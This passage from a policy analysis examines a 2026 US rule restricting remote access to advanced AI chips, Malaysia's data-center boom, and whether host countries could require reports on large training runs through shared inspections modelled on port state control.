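The threshold for a "large amount" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure used in export controls. One B200 chip scores 36,000. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100 chips or 334 B200 chips exceed the threshold. At 40% of peak speed, 334 B200s would need about 385 days to perform 10²⁵ operations, so the rule applies to many customers that are much too small to train a flagship model.

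Two features of the rule would also be useful in a reporting law. The threshold applies to the combined computing power of "linked data centers" that share their work, so a company can't stay below it by spreading its chips over several connected sites. A chip supplier also has to find out how the data center's operator checks its customers, including who owns them. If the operator can't or won't say, the supplier is presumed to know of the forbidden use until it clears up the doubt, which gives operators a reason to question their tenants.

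The exemption for "commercial recommender systems" is harder to enforce. A data center does not need the license for computing power that a customer uses exclusively to rank, filter or suggest products and content, as long as someone files a report with the Bureau. ByteDance has a genuine use for this exemption, but it also gives a developer with something to hide a legal reason to describe its training run as video recommendation. An inspector in Johor could check whether that description is true much more easily than an official in Washington could.

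Data centers that already served the listed companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. Otherwise they face "future export restrictions". WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule does not identify the prohibition that such a license would lift. The firm also doubts that the Bureau has legal authority for all of the rule. The Bureau used to advise companies that providing computing power was a service outside its export regulations, and it supported a bill to extend its powers, which Congress has not passed. The Bureau now argues that part of the ban has applied since 2023, a claim that Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls contestable. A court could therefore strike down parts of the rule, and a host country that relied on it entirely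 would have no rules of its own to replace them.

### Export control and safety reporting compared

The American rule covers some of the same data halls and developers as the 2023 proposal, but it aims to keep companies in rival countries from using American chips to train or run advanced models. A safety report, by contrast, is meant to inform a government about a powerful model in time to act, whoever is building it.

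| | Malaysia's disclosure plan | American remote-access rule | Reporting of training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Stop restricted chips from leaving the country | Deny computing power to companies from listed countries | Learn about powerful models early |
| Trigger | Importing chips under American export control | More than 12 million units of performance for such companies | A run above a set size, such as 10²⁵ FLOP |
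| Who has duties | Data center operators | Chip suppliers, data center owners and operators | Developers, tenants and operators |
| Effect on the training run | None | No run without a license | The run can start once the developer has given notice |
| Main omission | What the chips compute | Developers from unlisted countries | Smuggled chips that nobody uses for a large run |

For a government worried about dangerous models, the rule leaves out some of the largest training runs and includes much work that poses little danger. An American developer could train a model with 10²⁶ operations in Johor without a license under either part of the rule, while a Chinese university's company that rented 800 H100s to serve a harmless model could need one.

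### Losing tenants to a laxer host

One objection to strict rules is that tenants will move to a country without them. Malaysia has a lot to lose if they do. Data centers and cloud computing made up RM123.5 billion, or 35%, of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. In 2021 the sector accounted for RM1.25 billion, or 0.4%, according to Teoh. Approved investment overstates the sector's value to Malaysia, since companies spend much of the money on imported chips and may never build some of the projects, but the sector is still too large for ministers to ignore.

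Johor owes part of its boom to restrictions in Singapore, which stopped approving new data centers in 2019 to save land and electricity and resumed in 2022 with strict limits. Developers built across the strait in Johor instead. Cheap land and power would have attracted some of them anyway, but the episode suggests that new projects do move when a neighboring country stops approving them. However, a pause on approvals is far harsher than a duty to file reports.

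The financial reaction in November 2026 was also severe. Bankers told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centers had stalled and that they expected delays of up to six months. Shares of YTL Power, whose parent runs data centers in partnership with Nvidia, lost an eighth of their value, or RM5.5 billion, in a few days. DayOne and the Australian company Firmus Grid put their stock market listings on hold, and AirTrunk postponed a plan to raise $1.5 billion. A source in Shanghai who once managed a Malaysian project told The Straits Times that up to half of the capacity already contracted in Southeast Asia might never materialize.

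The lenders feared losing American chips and Chinese customers, so none of this is evidence about reporting duties or inspections. One banker said that no lender would finance a company once the United States began to investigate it. If anything, a host that could prove its tenants were complying would have been in less trouble. The damage to Malaysia's economy may also be limited. In the worst case CIMB Bank considered, with six months of disruption and a quarter of construction postponed, growth in 2027 would be 0.19 percentage points lower, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The economy grew by 5.5% in the third quarter of 2026.

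### What it costs to leave

Whether inspections drive tenants away depends on what inspections cost compared with moving. If the tenant with 5,000 B200 chips in a 10-megawatt hall moved them and they stood idle for 60 days, it would lose 7.2 million chip-hours, worth about $29 million at $4 each. If its lease had two years left, it would also owe up to $36 million in rent. It would have to pay for shipping and insurance too, and get permission from both Malaysia and the United States to export the chips. By comparison, its share of a $1.3 million budget for a ten-person inspectorate, spread over Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts, would be about $9,300 a year.

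A security deposit is a heavier burden than an inspection. If one host demanded the $250 million deposit discussed earlier, a host that required none could undercut it by about a tenth.

That difference matters most to a developer that owns no chips. When its contract ends, it can start the next run in another country, and the move costs it only any difference in price. A host that introduces strict rules will therefore probably keep its existing data halls but may lose future runs. Developers with something to hide will be the first to leave. The host may welcome their departure, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know about every large run, because those developers will move to a country that doesn't require reports.

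Malaysia has already announced another requirement that could put off customers. Johari told Parliament in October 2026 that data centers would have to pay for reserved electricity whether or not they used it. Bankers report that operators still say demand exceeds supply. As long as that is true, a host can impose conditions that would drive customers away in a weaker market.

### Why a lax host may lose more

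In the American rule, the Bureau directly threatens host countries. It says it will monitor those that tolerate evasion and will consider restricting imports from them, requiring new licenses for chips, downgrading their status in the export control system, and blacklisting the people and companies involved.

Host governments also stand to gain from inspections. When the Bureau decides on licenses for the five named countries, it will consider how effective each country's export controls are and how well that country cooperates on enforcement, according to The National Law Review (2026). A host that inspects its data centers could therefore receive chips faster than one that doesn't, and cheap land and low taxes are worth little to an AI company without chips.

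A simple comparison puts these pressures together. Let d be the share of the host's data center business that strict rules would drive away, c the increase in the risk of an American cutoff if the host stays lax, and k the share of the business that a cutoff would destroy. The host does better with strict rules if:

c × k > d

Half of Malaysia's capacity reportedly serves the Chinese market. If strict rules drove away a fifth of that half, d would be 10%, which is 140 megawatts, or about $250 million a year at the rent assumed earlier. If a cutoff would cost the country only half its business, because installed chips would keep working, strict rules would pay only if staying lax raised the risk of a cutoff by more than 20 percentage points. Given the events of November 2026, an increase that large is believable for a country that ignores smuggling, but not for one that merely fails to ask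 about training runs, since the United States has not asked any host to do that.

This explains why Malaysia's government proposed to collect the information that protects its supply of chips, but not the information that would mainly serve safety. If the United States wanted hosts to require reports on training runs, it could factor such reports into license decisions. Until it does, a host will require them only if it wants the information for its own reasons.

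### Ships and harbors

Countries can reduce the competition for tenants by adopting the same rules together. Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, told The Straits Times that Southeast Asian countries should coordinate their response in making the region's case to Washington. He was not suggesting common inspections, for which shipping is a better precedent.

A ship's safety is primarily the responsibility of the country whose flag it flies, and owners can register in countries that check very little. In 1982, a group of European countries therefore agreed in the Paris Memorandum to inspect foreign ships in their harbors by common rules, a practice called port state control. It works as follows:

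1. Officers board a ship in port and check its certificates and general condition. If they find clear grounds for concern, they examine it in detail.
2. They can detain a dangerous ship until the owner has repaired it.
3. They enter the result in a database that all member countries use.
4. The ship's record helps determine when the next inspection is due. High-risk ships are due about every six months and low-risk ships every two to three years.
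5. If a ship has been detained repeatedly, the Paris countries can ban it from all their ports.

The inspections also apply to ships from countries that never signed the safety treaties, so an owner gains nothing by registering a ship in one of them. In 2018, the Paris countries carried out about 18,000 inspections and detained about 570 ships, or roughly 3%. Members of a similar agreement for Asia and the Pacific, the Tokyo Memorandum of 1993, carried out about 31,600 inspections and 930 detentions that year. Bans are much rarer, affecting a few dozen ships a year at most.

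In the Paris region, the detention rate had been above 9% in 2000. Shared inspections probably contributed to the decline, though owners also scrapped many old ships then and international safety rules tightened. The record does show that dozens of countries that compete for trade can run common inspections for decades. Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia all belong to the Tokyo Memorandum, and Brazil belongs to a Latin American agreement, so all five countries named in the American rule already inspect foreign ships this way.

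The comparison with port inspections fails in several respects. A ship has to go where its cargo is, so an owner that trades with Europe can't avoid European harbors, whereas a developer can use any country with enough chips, electricity and network capacity. Ships also move from port to port, which gives several countries a chance to inspect the same one, while a data hall stays under a single government. Finally, port inspectors enforce international ship safety treaties that existed before the Paris Memorandum, but no treaty defines a reportable training run.

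Hosts would have to adapt the system so that the shared record tracks tenants, developers and chip serial numbers, because companies and chips can move between countries. If Malaysia found that a tenant had filed a false report, Thailand could prioritize inspecting that company's hall in Thailand. By comparing their tenants' reports, the two countries could also work out the total size of a training run split between them.

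The group could be smaller than the one for shipping, because few countries have the electricity and advanced chips for a flagship training run, and even fewer can get more chips without American approval. If the main hosts in Southeast Asia banned a dishonest developer, the ban would have some effect, but Moonshot's search for capacity in Europe shows how quickly a developer can look beyond the region. Cutting off the supply of chips would be the equivalent of closing every harbor, and only the United States and its main suppliers can do that.

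### Enforcing another country's rules

Malaysia's government has long said that it recognizes only United Nations sanctions. It repeated this in 2024 to American officials who wanted its help against shipments of Iranian oil. But it took a different position on chips in November 2026. Second Finance Minister Amir Hamzah Azizan said, "We will comply," and Johari told operators that they should not operate in Malaysia if they were not prepared to follow American rules.

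A Malaysian critic would have good reasons to object. WilmerHale explains that the Bureau treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as a "transfer" that requires American authorization. A Malaysian company could therefore need a foreign government's permission to take on a new customer for chips it already owns and houses in Malaysia. Malaysia has lost some control over its own industry under a rule it had no vote on.

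The objection is much weaker against a reporting law that the host passes itself. Parliament would decide whether to adopt it, the same threshold would apply to American and Chinese developers, and the reports would go to Malaysian officials. The host could still help foreign investigators by answering specific requests supported by evidence, which is roughly what Johari asked for when he said that accusers should produce the shipping documents. Foreign investigators should also share information with the host. Singapore's authorities said in November 2026 that they had received "limited information or assistance" from the United States in their investigation of Megaspeed and other companies. The American rule requires suppliers to report sales to exempt buyers in the five countries every month, so the Bureau will soon have part of the list that Malaysia lacks.

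However, a host that withholds its reports may wait longer for chips, because the Bureau considers a country's cooperation when it decides on licenses. If the host passes on every report, developers that need an American license will stop filing. As a compromise, the host could routinely share chip locations and evidence of smuggling, but release a report on a training run only if officials see a safety risk or a court approves. The United States probably would not accept this for Chinese developers, since it wants to prevent their training runs.

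### Singapore and the United Arab Emirates

Singapore's government has said that it isn't obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls but will not tolerate companies that use deception to get around them. In February 2025, prosecutors charged three men with fraud, which is a crime in Singapore regardless of American law, for allegedly misleading suppliers about who would use their servers. The servers were worth about $390 million, went on to Malaysia, and may have contained Nvidia chips.

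A host could treat training reports the same way, punishing false statements and leaving other governments to judge the training run itself. Singapore is also better placed to insist on honest answers. Because its land and electricity are so limited, it chooses which data centers to approve and can favor companies that accept its conditions. But it has used this power mostly to save energy, and it has not required reports on training runs either.

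The United Arab Emirates has sought American approval for individual companies. In 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Emirati AI company that had promised to remove Chinese equipment, under an arrangement that both governments supported. The November 2026 rule takes a similar approach. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that advanced chips for the Emirates also need a license, except in transactions involving only certain preapproved entities. Approving individual companies works for a country where a few large companies run most of the AI data centers and the government knows them well. It is harder to apply to a colocation building in Johor, where the approved company may be the landlord and the developer a customer of one of its tenants.
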